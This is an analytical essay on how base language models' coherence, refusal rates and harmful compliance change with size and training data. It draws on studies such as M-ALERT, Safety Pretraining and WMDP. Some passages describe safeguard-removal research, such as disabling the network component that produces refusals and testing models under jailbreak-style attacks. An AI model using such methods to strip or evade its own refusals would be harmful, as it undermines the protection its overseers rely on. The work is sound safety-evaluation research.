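Even with separate labels, some answers are hard to classify. A vague reply with no usable advice could be a failed attempt to help or a deliberate way of withholding help. Nawal and colleagues audited 200 harmless answers that the small models had given when told to reply in Chinese or Hindi. The audit labeled 40% as refusals and 51.5% as failures or excuses about language. The second share drops to 34.5% if vague replies don't count as failures. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so these shares are estimates.

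Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. That would have exposed the single-letter answers, but it would miss two failures that are common in base models. Text that keeps repeating one sentence has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, and a fluent answer to a different question has normal perplexity. Labeling whether each answer addresses the request would catch both failures.

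### How coherence grows with size

The best measurements of $c$ in base models come from harmless questions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They put a few unrelated trivia questions and answers before each one, had models reply, and judged by hand whether each reply was true and whether it was informative, meaning it told the reader something relevant. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest falsely predicted seven years of bad luck.

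Giving a false but informative answer is a harmless parallel to harmful compliance. In both cases, the model has to address the question and repeat something from its training text that it would be better not to repeat. Lin and colleagues publish the share of answers that are informative and the share that are both informative and true. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share that are informative but false.

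| Base model | Informative answers | Informative but false | False share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 72.7% | 58.5% | 80% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 86.3% | 67.0% | 78% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 95.5% | 76.2% | 80% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 97.6% | 79.4% | 81% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 54.3% | 44.0% | 81% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 74.5% | 58.3% | 78% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 78.9% | 57.0% | 72% |
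| GPT-J, 6 billion | 90.0% | 71.8% | 80% |

In both series, informative answers become more common with each increase in model size. For GPT-3, the rate levels off near 7 billion parameters, and the next model, which is 26 times as large, adds only 2 points. For GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the rate is still rising at 6 billion.

The last column hardly changes with size. About 80% of a GPT-3 model's informative answers are false, at both 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Larger models give more false answers here because they give more informative ones. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful, and in GPT-3 the small model's advantage comes from answers like the one about the mirror, which count as true because they contain no false claims. The four-step argument is the same claim applied to harmful requests.

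Two details of the test weaken the parallel. Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by trying them on the largest GPT-3 model and dropping those it consistently got right, which raises that model's share of false answers. On questions chosen without this filter, the share might fall with size. Rambling by smaller models also can't fully explain why larger models did worse. In a multiple-choice version, where a model only rates ready-made answers and can't ramble, GPT-J still scored 12% below the smallest GPT-Neo model.

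One result in the table counts against the first step of the argument. Even the 125-million-parameter model gave an informative answer more than half of the time, far above the 15% in the invented example. If a base model that small complied in 90% of its coherent answers but had a harmful compliance rate of only 5%, just one in ten of its compliant answers could contain anything useful. The model's lack of knowledge would then prevent more harm than its incoherence. However, harmful help usually takes more than one sentence, and small models do worse at longer texts.

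In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) gave models the first sentence of a news article and paid crowdworkers to mark every error in the paragraph each model wrote next. Incoherent passages became rarer from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) to GPT-3 (175 billion). Passages that strayed from the opening sentence stopped becoming rarer after GPT-2 XL. This plateau may be partly noise, because workers often marked human writing as straying too, and the researchers suspect many of those marks were mistakes.

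In another example from the same study, GPT-2 Small contradicted itself less than most of the larger models. Dou and colleagues think this is because its text is so confused that it seldom makes a clear point it could later contradict. If they are right, its low count of contradictions is not evidence that it reasons more consistently.

As language models get larger, they learn to write grammatically before they learn to stay on the subject. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, had models complete about 50 openings of children's stories and asked GPT-4 to grade the results out of 10. GPT-2's grammar score rose from 5.4 at 125 million parameters to 6.3 at 355 million, then only to 6.4 at 774 million. Its score for consistency with the opening rose from 4.3 to 5.3 and then to 6.0. At these sizes a base model may write a grammatical answer that has little to do with the request, and a judge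 that looks for garbled text would not flag it.

Eldan and Li also show that size isn't the only cause of incoherence. They trained very small models only on simple stories in a young child's vocabulary, and one with fewer than 10 million parameters scored 8.0 for consistency. The test suits these models because they only have to write the kind of text they were trained on. But the result suggests that small models trained on ordinary web text are incoherent partly because the text covers more than they can learn. A developer could make a small base model more coherent by changing its training text, without adding parameters.

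Newer small base models do seem more coherent. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared base models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, after showing each model three example answers. Llama 2 scored 5.8 at 7 billion parameters and 7.6 at 70 billion. Llama 3 scored 6.8 at 8 billion and 7.7 at 70 billion, so the gap between small and large was about half as wide. MT-Bench also rewards knowledge and good writing, so coherence alone may have levelled off sooner than these scores suggest.

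Large base models still have trouble following longer conversations. On follow-up questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's score fell to 5.1, and the GPT-4 base model's score fell from 8.0 to 5.0. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the example answers caused the drop, because none of them included a follow-up. Using examples that did include one raised an 8-billion-parameter model's follow-up score from 5.3 to 6.4.

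Sampling settings can matter as much as size. With well-chosen settings, two base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored above 6 on the first MT-Bench question without any examples. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-3's text contained more errors than GPT-2 XL's under the worst settings they tried, although GPT-3 has over 100 times as many parameters. A study that used the same settings for every model could therefore report a trend with size that would change under other settings.

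Untuned models look much weaker when compared with tuned ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the tuned model's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that the base model OLMo-7B won only 4.7% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version. These results show that size is a poor substitute for tuning, but they don't measure $c$, because a model can lose nearly every comparison with on-topic answers that are worse than its rival's.

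On mathematics, where a program can check the answer, the gap between base and tuned models narrows with size. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave models 20 tries at each problem. On one test, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, while base models above 70 billion parameters did about as well as tuned ones. But allowing 20 tries can hide many failures, because a model that solves a problem only one time in five has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries.

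The evidence supports the second step of the argument, but mainly for small models. Between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, GPT-3's share of informative answers grew by a factor of 1.31. If the share of coherent answers to harmful requests grew by the same factor and their substance stayed the same, compliance among coherent answers would have to fall by 24% to cancel that growth. Between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the share of informative answers grew by a factor of only 1.02, so a 2% fall would be enough. Longer and harder requests probably leave more room for coherence to grow. But for questions that a 7-billion-parameter base model can already follow, any large rise in harmful compliance beyond that size has to come from more substantial answers or more frequent compliance.

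## Whether larger base models refuse more harmful requests

Base models refuse some harmful requests even without safety tuning. If larger ones refused more often, that could offset the danger from their more coherent answers. Published refusal rates for direct requests range from 13% to 97.5%, but most of that range occurs between models of nearly the same size. Training data seems to matter far more than size, as it does for toxicity. There is little evidence on how size affects refusals within a model family, and a comparison of two Qwen2.5 models shows no increase in the larger one.

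### Base models do refuse

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024) still held that base models don't refuse harmful requests. But it also found that a pattern of internal activity linked to refusals in chat models appears in their base models, which suggested that safety tuning builds on something a base model has already learned.

Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Meta's first LLaMA (7 billion) and Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion). A program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, while their chat versions refused 90%.

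Opening phrases are a rough guide to whether a model refused. Base models decline in many ways, so the program probably missed some refusals, as the researchers expected. It would also have counted an answer as a refusal if the model apologised and then gave the requested help.

The models also always took the most likely next token, so 48% isn't the chance that a user would get a refusal. Suppose a model gives a refusal a 40% chance and three different helpful answers a 20% chance each. The test would record a refusal every time, but a user who samples at random would get help 60% of the time.

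Kissane and colleagues also tested Pythia 12B, the largest model in the family that provided the best evidence on toxicity. It refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When they began the prompt with two sentences about an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, the refusal rate rose to 100% with no change in model size.

### Refusals that claim ignorance

LLaMA's refusals tended to be short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, a chat model built from it, gave long moral explanations. Some of LLaMA's answers were only claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals". Pythia also produced many of these when given the description of an assistant.

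The researchers' best guess is that base models are imitating apologetic replies that people often write online. For example, when someone asks a forum how to fix a dishwasher, a few people will reply that they're sorry but don't know. A base model can predict such a reply without having learned anything about harm.

Testing harmless requests as well would show how many refusals are due to harm. If a model declines 13 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 similar harmless ones, only about 3 percentage points of its refusal rate reflect the harm, and the rest reflects a general tendency to decline.

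Incompetent refusals withhold harmful help just as well as principled ones do, but the rates of the two may change differently with model size. Larger models might write fewer incompetent refusals if they are better at predicting what a knowledgeable assistant would write. They might also write principled refusals instead, which would leave the total refusal rate unchanged.

### Too few models to show a trend

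Kissane and colleagues compared three models, the largest of which has 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models come from different families, so comparing them can't show how size affects refusals. They also differed in training text and dialogue format. Qwen worked well with its own chat format, but Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense with its own, so the researchers used a simpler version for Gemma.

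The style of the refusals doesn't follow size either. Many of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals read like a chat model's, but those from LLaMA, which has 14 times as many parameters, did not. Pythia 12B is larger than the other three models and refused far less often than their average. Its older training text could explain this as well as its size could, so a line fitted to all four models' refusal rates wouldn't show that refusals become rarer because of size.

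A comparison within one family avoids most of these problems. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, published in April 2026, reports that the Qwen2.5 base models refused 48% of harmful requests at 14 billion parameters and 40% at 32 billion. If each model answered 100 requests, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so the 8-point drop is weak evidence that refusals fall with size. The result does suggest that doubling a model's size doesn't greatly increase refusals.

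The researchers tested a known way of getting around refusals, so the two models might compare differently on direct requests. Their count also includes answers that contain a warning. Both models are well above the sizes at which coherence grows fastest, so comparing them can't show whether refusals become more common between, say, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Pythia would be a good model family for a fuller test. Researchers could give all eight sizes the same requests in the same format, then have people label each answer as a refusal, compliance or neither.

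### Refusals and compliance can rise together

Even if refusal rates clearly rose with size, larger models might be just as willing to comply. A model has to write a coherent answer to refuse, so incoherence lowers its refusal rate as well as its compliance rate. Let $r$ be the share of all answers that are refusals, with $c$ (coherent answers) and $w$ (the share of those that comply) as in the earlier formula. If every coherent answer either complies or refuses, then

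$$r=c\,(1-w),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=1-\frac{r}{c}$$

Two invented models show why this matters.

| Invented base model | Coherent and on topic | Refusals, share of all answers | Compliance, share of all answers | Compliance, share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 12% | 18% | 60% |
| Large | 95% | 38% | 57% | 60% |

The large model refuses harmful requests about three times as often as the small one, but it also complies with them about three times as often, so reporting only refusals would make the large model look safer.

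Pythia's 13% refusal rate has the same problem. If only about a quarter of the model's responses were on topic, counting refusals, then half of its on-topic responses were refusals. If 90% were on topic, about one in seven of those were refusals. We can't tell from the refusal rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

### Similar sizes, very different refusal rates

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three base models refused harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public test set. Llama 3 8B refused 48%, Qwen2.5 7B 35% and Mistral 7B 16%. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used 200 direct requests from another test set and measured refusal rates of 97.5% for the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.5% for Ministral 3 8B.

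Within each study, the highest refusal rate is about three times the lowest, even though the models differ by only about a billion parameters. An effect of size would have to be very large to be detectable amid this much variation.

The two Llama versions had almost the same refusal rate, which suggests that the two sets of requests were about equally easy to refuse. If so, the refusal rate of Qwen's base models rose by about 60 points between versions 2.5 and 3.5, while their size grew only from 7 to 9 billion parameters. A reader who compared the models without considering their versions could easily mistake the increase for an effect of size.

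Different tests can also rank models differently. Llama had the highest refusal rate of the three models that Yu and colleagues tested. In the April 2026 study, where the testers tried to get around refusals, Llama 3.1 8B had a refusal rate of only 19%, below Mistral 7B (23%) and both Qwen2.5 models. It would therefore be unreliable to look for a trend with size by combining refusal rates from several studies.

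Refusals seem to provide much of the protection in base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues identified a part of each network, less than 1% of it, that could produce refusals by itself. When they disabled that part, refusal rates on another standard set of harmful requests fell below 1%, and the share of requests that the models complied with rose from 33–48% to 88–91%. Disabling a random part of the same size had a much smaller effect.

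Incoherence does not seem to be the main reason these models appeared safe, because they became unsafe without their refusals. The experiment may overstate the role of refusals, since the researchers chose what to disable partly so that the rest of the model would comply. But the models were evidently coherent enough to attempt an answer to most harmful requests. The argument that small base models are safe only because they write nonsense probably applies to much smaller models than these.

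### How refusals change during base training

A model's refusal rate can change even when its size stays fixed, as it did in Olmo 3. An April 2026 study tested the 7-billion-parameter version after each stage of training. The study used a program to flag both refusals and warnings, and a separate classifier to score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

| Olmo 3 7B after | Flagged as a refusal or warning | Average harmfulness |
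|---|---|---|
| Main base training | 33% | 0.70 |
| Middle stage, with instruction data | 45% | 0.65 |
| Training on long texts | 50% | 0.67 |
| Supervised instruction tuning | 46% | 0.59 |
| Preference tuning | 79% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87% | 0.45 |

The share of flagged answers rose by 17 points during base training, ending slightly higher than it was after the supervised instruction tuning that followed. The largest increase came in the middle stage of base training, when the developers added instruction data. The instruction data is a plausible cause, but that stage also included more text of other kinds, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

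The average harmfulness score fell by only 0.03 as answers flagged as refusals became more common. If the extra 17 percentage points of flagged answers had been true refusals, the score should have fallen by about 0.12 (17% of 0.70).

The scores also show that some flagged answers were harmful. After the long-text stage, half of the answers were unflagged. Even if all of those had scored the maximum of 1, they would have contributed only 0.50 to the average of 0.67. The flagged answers must have supplied the other 0.17, which means that they averaged at least

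$$\frac{0.67-0.50}{0.50}=0.34$$

True refusals should score close to 0, so many flagged answers must have combined a warning with harmful content. During base training, Olmo 3 may have learned to use cautious phrases faster than it learned to withhold help. Counting only cautious phrases would make this look like an improvement in safety.

### Where the refusals come from

Base models probably learn some of their refusals from ordinary human refusals in their training text. Pythia's training text dates from 2020, and Meta trained the first LLaMA on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Both models refused some harmful requests, so copied ChatGPT conversations can't be the only cause. LLaMA refused about half of the requests and Pythia refused 13%, but the difference may be because Pythia wrote more nonsense.

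Newer base models may refuse in a more familiar style because people have posted many conversations with chatbots online since 2022, including some in which an AI assistant politely refuses. Kissane and colleagues found that one pattern of internal activity controls refusals in both the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Suppressing this pattern in the base models almost eliminated refusals, but suppressing the equivalent pattern in LLaMA's base model didn't have this effect.

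This fits the idea that newer base models learn from chatbots to refuse requests, and that tuning strengthens what they have learned. But Kissane and colleagues caution that the difference could instead be due to LLaMA being less capable than the newer models.

Some developers add text that makes refusals more likely. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write and filter some of Qwen2's base training text, and also included instruction data. If a chat model that refuses harmful requests writes some of the training text, the new base model may learn to refuse them too. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's training text, which could also raise the refusal rate by leaving fewer examples of someone answering a harmful request.

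Peng and colleagues likewise suggest that filtering and safety examples may explain the refusals they measured. Ordinary web text is unlikely to explain Qwen3.5 9B's refusals. Llama 3.1 8B was presumably trained on plenty of human refusals and chatbot transcripts too, yet it refused only half as often.

What people write about AI may also affect how a base model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character. If most stories about AI describe it as deceptive, a base model asked to continue as an AI assistant may behave worse. However, the blog post *to what extent is qwen3 32b predicting its persona* describes later results which suggest that this effect is small compared with that of reinforcement learning and doesn't carry over well to new situations.

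The idea of an alignment prior also affects how to read the refusal rates, because researchers usually label the speaker in their dialogue format "Assistant" and so measure how often that character refuses. The same base model might refuse much less often if the label named a villain in a novel.

### What happens when developers change the data

The clearest evidence that training data can make a base model safer comes from *Safety Pretraining* by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text and on a version designed for safety. For the safer version, they had language models rewrite potentially harmful pages to explain the risks. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a request, then turned those conversations into educational articles about ethics. They also marked unsafe passages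 with a special tag.

The researchers tested the models before any tuning by giving them harmful requests rewritten as openings to continue. The ordinary model gave harmful continuations 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on the safer text. The two models scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so weaker ability doesn't explain the difference.

This measures harmful continuations, so it doesn't show how many of the harmless ones were refusals. A model trained on educational articles might continue a harmful opening with a paragraph about its dangers, which is safe but isn't a refusal. The experiment also used only one model size, so it can't show whether safer data works better on larger models.

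To see which changes helped, Maini and colleagues trained more models, adding the changes one at a time. They tuned each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then trained it on school math problems and measured how often it gave harmful answers.

| Base training text | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| All the original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
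| The same, with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles | 20.0% |

Adding the tags lowered the rate further, to about 8%. These figures come from tuned models, so they measure how well safety tuning survived later training. Base models may respond differently to the same changes. The order also matters, because the ethics articles might have had a larger or smaller effect if the researchers had added them before the refusal conversations.

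Surprisingly, filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. The 5-point difference may also be partly due to chance variation between training runs. Either way, the result casts doubt on whether filtering alone explains why some base models refuse so often.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found another reason why filtering may not be enough. They trained models with 135 million parameters on text about an invented world of drugs and their effects. The filtered training text included statements about what each drug causes, including harmful effects, but none that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it. The researchers then tuned the models to refuse questions asking which drug causes a given harmful effect.

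The model trained on filtered text still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of tests under one kind of attack, and in 43.2% after further training on harmless data. It had evidently learned to reverse the facts it knew. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

If larger models are better at this kind of inference, filtering may protect them less than it protects small ones. Harmful compliance could then rise with size even when the data stays the same. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with larger models.

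### Whether these models are still untuned

The models that Maini and colleagues tested before tuning are base models by the usual definition, but their training text contained refusals that the researchers had produced for it, much like the examples developers use in safety tuning. In another experiment, Li and colleagues went further and inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words. Training on such text gives a model a lot of practice at judging safety without separate safety tuning.

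For many commercial models, outsiders can't tell how much of this the developer has done. The model card for the base version of Qwen3.5 9B describes it as a "pre-trained only model", but also lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". Alibaba may have copied the second label from the card for the chat version. If that label is accurate, we may learn little from the 97.5% refusal rate about models that have only learned to predict text.

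The argument about small base models assumes that base training doesn't make larger models much less likely to comply with harmful requests. This is plausible for a model like Pythia, whose developers added no refusals to its training text. It may be false for a family whose training text contains many refusals, because larger models may learn from them more fully and apply them to more kinds of request. The effect of size on refusals could differ between older and newer families, so a test on Pythia alone wouldn't show how current base models behave.

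## Direct measurements of harmful compliance, and how serious the harm is

Few researchers have measured how often base models of several sizes give harmful answers, and their results don't show the increase with size that the four-step argument predicts. In the largest study, unsafe answers mostly became rarer as base models grew. But larger models also answer more accurately, and an accurate answer to a dangerous question can do more harm than a wrong one. A flat or falling rate of harmful answers therefore isn't enough to determine which models are more dangerous.

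### Results by size

The largest study, *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024), uses M-ALERT, a set of about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages. The prompts cover 32 kinds of risk, including hate speech, theft, drugs and weapons. Each model wrote up to 200 tokens in response to each prompt, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, labelled every response safe or unsafe. Most of the models are chat models, but the study also includes base models from three families.

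Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, ran a much smaller test that gave two Llama base models 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. A program searched the first 250 characters of each answer for typical refusal phrases.

Wang and colleagues studied how people could misuse base models. They had GPT-4 rate the quality of harmful answers from Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The scores were similar across sizes, both when the researchers asked directly (3.05, 2.83 and 3.13 out of 5) and when they gave the models examples (4.30, 4.15 and 4.20).

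| Study | Base models | Requests | Judge | Result, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues | Qwen2.5: 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion | 15,000 in each of five languages | Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe: 39%, 39%, 32%, 24%, 13%, 12%, 21% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Llama 3.2: 1 and 3 billion; Llama 3.1: 8 billion | The same | Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe: 42%, 36%, 31% |
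| Friedrich and colleagues | Gemma 2: 2, 9 and 27 billion | The same | Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe: 32%, 31%, 29% |
| Messenger | Llama 3.2: 3 billion; Llama 3.1: 8 billion | 20 | Search for refusal phrases | Compliance: 0.88, 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2: 7, 13 and 70 billion | 240 | GPT-4, scores from 1 to 5 | Quality when asked directly: 3.05, 2.83, 3.13 |

In Qwen2.5, the share of unsafe responses fell by about two thirds between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, then rose again at 72 billion. In Llama, it fell by 12 percentage points between 1 and 8 billion parameters. In Gemma 2, it fell by only 3 points over a more than tenfold increase in size.

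In their main text, Friedrich and colleagues conclude from these results that base models become safer with size, and that this trend is clearer than for tuned models. In an appendix, however, they report no clear improvement with size. Both descriptions are defensible. The trend is clear in two families up to a certain size, but less clear when the families are combined, because the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave more unsafe responses than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

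With 15,000 prompts, two equally safe models would rarely differ by more than about 1 point in any one language, so chance explains very little of the 9-point rise between the two largest Qwen models or of the fall before it. Either the effect of size reverses in this family, or the largest model's training differed in some other way.

Refusals learned during base training could explain the fall. Earlier Qwen models wrote some of Qwen2's training text. If they also wrote some of Qwen2.5's, the larger models may have learned more from the refusals in it. The M-ALERT scores can't confirm this, because a refusal and a harmless reply that misses the request both count as safe. Friedrich and colleagues also warn that developers may have trained on the English prompts, which had been public for over six months.

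### What 20 requests can show

Messenger's figures seem to count partial compliance as half a success. The program sorted answers into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance, and no whole number of successes out of 20 gives the reported 0.88. With half points, the 3-billion-parameter model would have scored 17.5 out of 20 (0.875) and the 8-billion-parameter model 15 out of 20. Another model in the study complied with 19 of the 20 requests but has a compliance rate of 97%, not 95%, which fits if the remaining answer earned half a point.

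The gap between the two base models is therefore two and a half requests. If we treat the scores as ordinary proportions, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.875\times0.125}{20}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{20}}\approx0.12$$

The difference is 0.125, almost exactly one standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.36, so the larger model could be somewhat more compliant, equally compliant or much less compliant. A researcher would need about 150 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Both models answered the same requests, so comparing them one request at a time could narrow the interval a little.

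M-ALERT tested the same two models with far more data and also found the smaller one less safe. The 3-billion-parameter model gave unsafe responses 36% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model 31%. In English alone, the gap shrinks to between 2 and 3 percentage points. The smaller model seems to be slightly less safe, but by much less than Messenger's figures suggest.

The two studies report very different overall levels of harmful compliance. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with 75% of requests by Messenger's count but gave unsafe responses to only 35% of the English M-ALERT prompts. The studies used different requests and also measured different things. Messenger searched for refusal phrases and counted every other answer as compliance, even if the model only repeated the question or wrote about something else. Messenger reports that spot-checks confirmed the labels, but with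 base models this method will tend to overstate how much harmful help they give.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the same kind of gap in their fine-tuned chat models, where compliance rates were generally higher than the rates of harmful answers. Many answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful. If small base models give more of these answers than large ones, a search for refusal phrases will make the small models look more compliant, and this alone could explain Messenger's result.

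### Where the predicted rise would have to be

The flat scores for Llama 2 are weak evidence against the four-step argument, because 7 billion parameters may already be past the range where base models write garbled answers. The earlier evidence from GPT-3 and from base models with their refusals disabled also supports this interpretation. If coherence drives the rise, most of it should occur in smaller models.

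The M-ALERT results cover that range and show the opposite. The unsafe share was highest in the smallest Llama model and close to its highest in the smallest Qwen model. Maini and colleagues measured a similar rate of harmful continuations, 44%, in their ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model. Base models with 1 or 2 billion parameters evidently don't look safe on these tests, which casts doubt on the argument's first step for current model families.

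One possible defense of the argument is that Llama Guard counts garbled answers as harmful, as it did with the single-letter answers described earlier. If half of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses missed the request, Llama Guard would have to wrongly mark about half of those responses unsafe for the model's true rate to be as low as the 13% measured for the 14-billion-parameter model.

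That is a large error, but the available check suggests that Llama Guard more often errs the other way. Friedrich and colleagues compared its labels with those of human reviewers on a random sample and found an agreement score of 84%, with most mistakes being unsafe responses that Llama Guard overlooked. They don't report agreement separately for small base models, where it matters most. Mislabelled misses probably explain some of the fall in Qwen2.5, but probably not all of it.

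The label "unsafe" covers more than harmful help. If a small model responds to a hateful question with three more hateful questions, it hasn't helped anyone, but a classifier could reasonably call the response unsafe. The M-ALERT rate would then mix compliance with toxicity, and even very small models can produce toxic text.

The results by language weakly support the idea that a model's poor ability makes it look less harmful. The smallest Qwen model gave unsafe responses to 45% of English prompts but only 32% of Italian ones. The next model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave unsafe responses to 36% of prompts in both languages. We would expect this if the smallest model's Italian was too poor to be harmful and the next model's was good enough. But the smallest Llama model was as unsafe in French as in English, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

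The predicted rise might also occur below 0.5 billion parameters, the smallest size in these studies. A rise confined to such small models would matter little in practice, because few people would choose one for any difficult task.

### Frequency and severity

All of these results measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, and they count every harmful answer equally, although some are clearly worse than others. For example, one unsafe chat model response that Friedrich and colleagues present is a fake news article in which a politician declares himself the greatest burger connoisseur of all time. M-ALERT counts this article the same as correct advice on making a weapon.

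Expected harm combines frequency and severity. If $H$ is the rate of harmful answers and $S$ is the average harm that one of them does, the expected harm per request is

$$E=H\times S$$

The earlier formula for harmful compliance included the share of answers with real substance, but it classed each answer as either substantive or not. Severity also depends on how accurate and complete the answer is, what it is about, and whether the user could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

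In a hypothetical example, two models each give 100 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests. For both, 90 of the answers are minor, such as an insult or an essay for a student to hand in, and do 1 unit of harm each. The other 10 are about something dangerous. The small model gets the facts wrong in these 10, so they also do 1 unit of harm each, while the large model gets the facts right, so its 10 do 21 units each.

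| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | 100 | 100 |
| Harm from the 90 minor answers | 90 | 90 |
| Harm from the 10 answers on dangerous topics | 10 | 210 |
| Total harm | 100 | 300 |

The rate is the same for both models, but the expected harm triples. All of the increase comes from 1% of the requests. A red-teaming study whose testers mostly try to elicit insults could easily miss this increase, which is one reason the flat trend in Anthropic's experiment is only partly reassuring.

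More severe harm can also outweigh a lower rate of unsafe responses. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave unsafe responses a third as often as the 0.5-billion-parameter model. If the larger model's average unsafe response did more than three times as much harm, the larger model would still be more dangerous.

The severity of insults probably grows little with model size, because an insult requires no knowledge. Knowledge matters more for technical subjects such as biological weapons. On M-ALERT's roughly 200 English prompts about these weapons, the unsafe share was 41% for the smallest Qwen2.5 base model, 6% at 14 billion parameters, and 37% at 72 billion. With so few prompts, 41% and 37% are statistically indistinguishable. Averaged over all five languages, the largest model had a lower unsafe share than the smallest (22% against 34%). But a model with 72 billion parameters very likely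 knows far more biology than one with half a billion, so similar rates in English could hide a large difference in severity.

### Hazardous knowledge

Researchers often measure dangerous knowledge with a multiple-choice test called WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 questions, written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, that cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms part of it, but don't ask for the dangerous information itself. The developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

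Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison by size in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. When they tested Meta's Llama 3 chat models on the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. These models are tuned, but their scores are probably a fair guide to the base models' knowledge. The researchers recorded which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse couldn't lower the score. They also found that safety measures reduced compliance but barely changed accuracy.

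A model that guesses at random gets 25%, so the raw scores understate the difference. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a=k+\frac{1-k}{4}$$

An accuracy of 55% corresponds to answering 40% of the questions correctly without guessing, and 85% corresponds to answering 80%. By this rough measure, the largest model answers twice as many questions as the smallest.

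The difference in usable help could be much greater for a task that requires several facts at once. If a task needs five facts and one mistake ruins it, a model that knows 40% of such facts gets all five right about 1% of the time, while a model that knows 80% does so about 33% of the time. These percentages are only an illustration, because they treat the facts as independent, which real facts aren't, and because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it.

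Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI also compared models without their safeguards. They found that accuracy multiplied by compliance, a rough measure of rate times severity, rose with model size in both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

WMDP no longer measures severity well among the strongest models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 79.4% of the chemistry questions correctly, the best result of any model it covers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports a best score of 78.2%, for GLM-5.3. Models became much more capable between the two reports, but the top score didn't rise. The questions that models still get wrong may be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. If so, comparing today's largest models on WMDP would show flat severity even if their ability to help with a dangerous task was growing fast.

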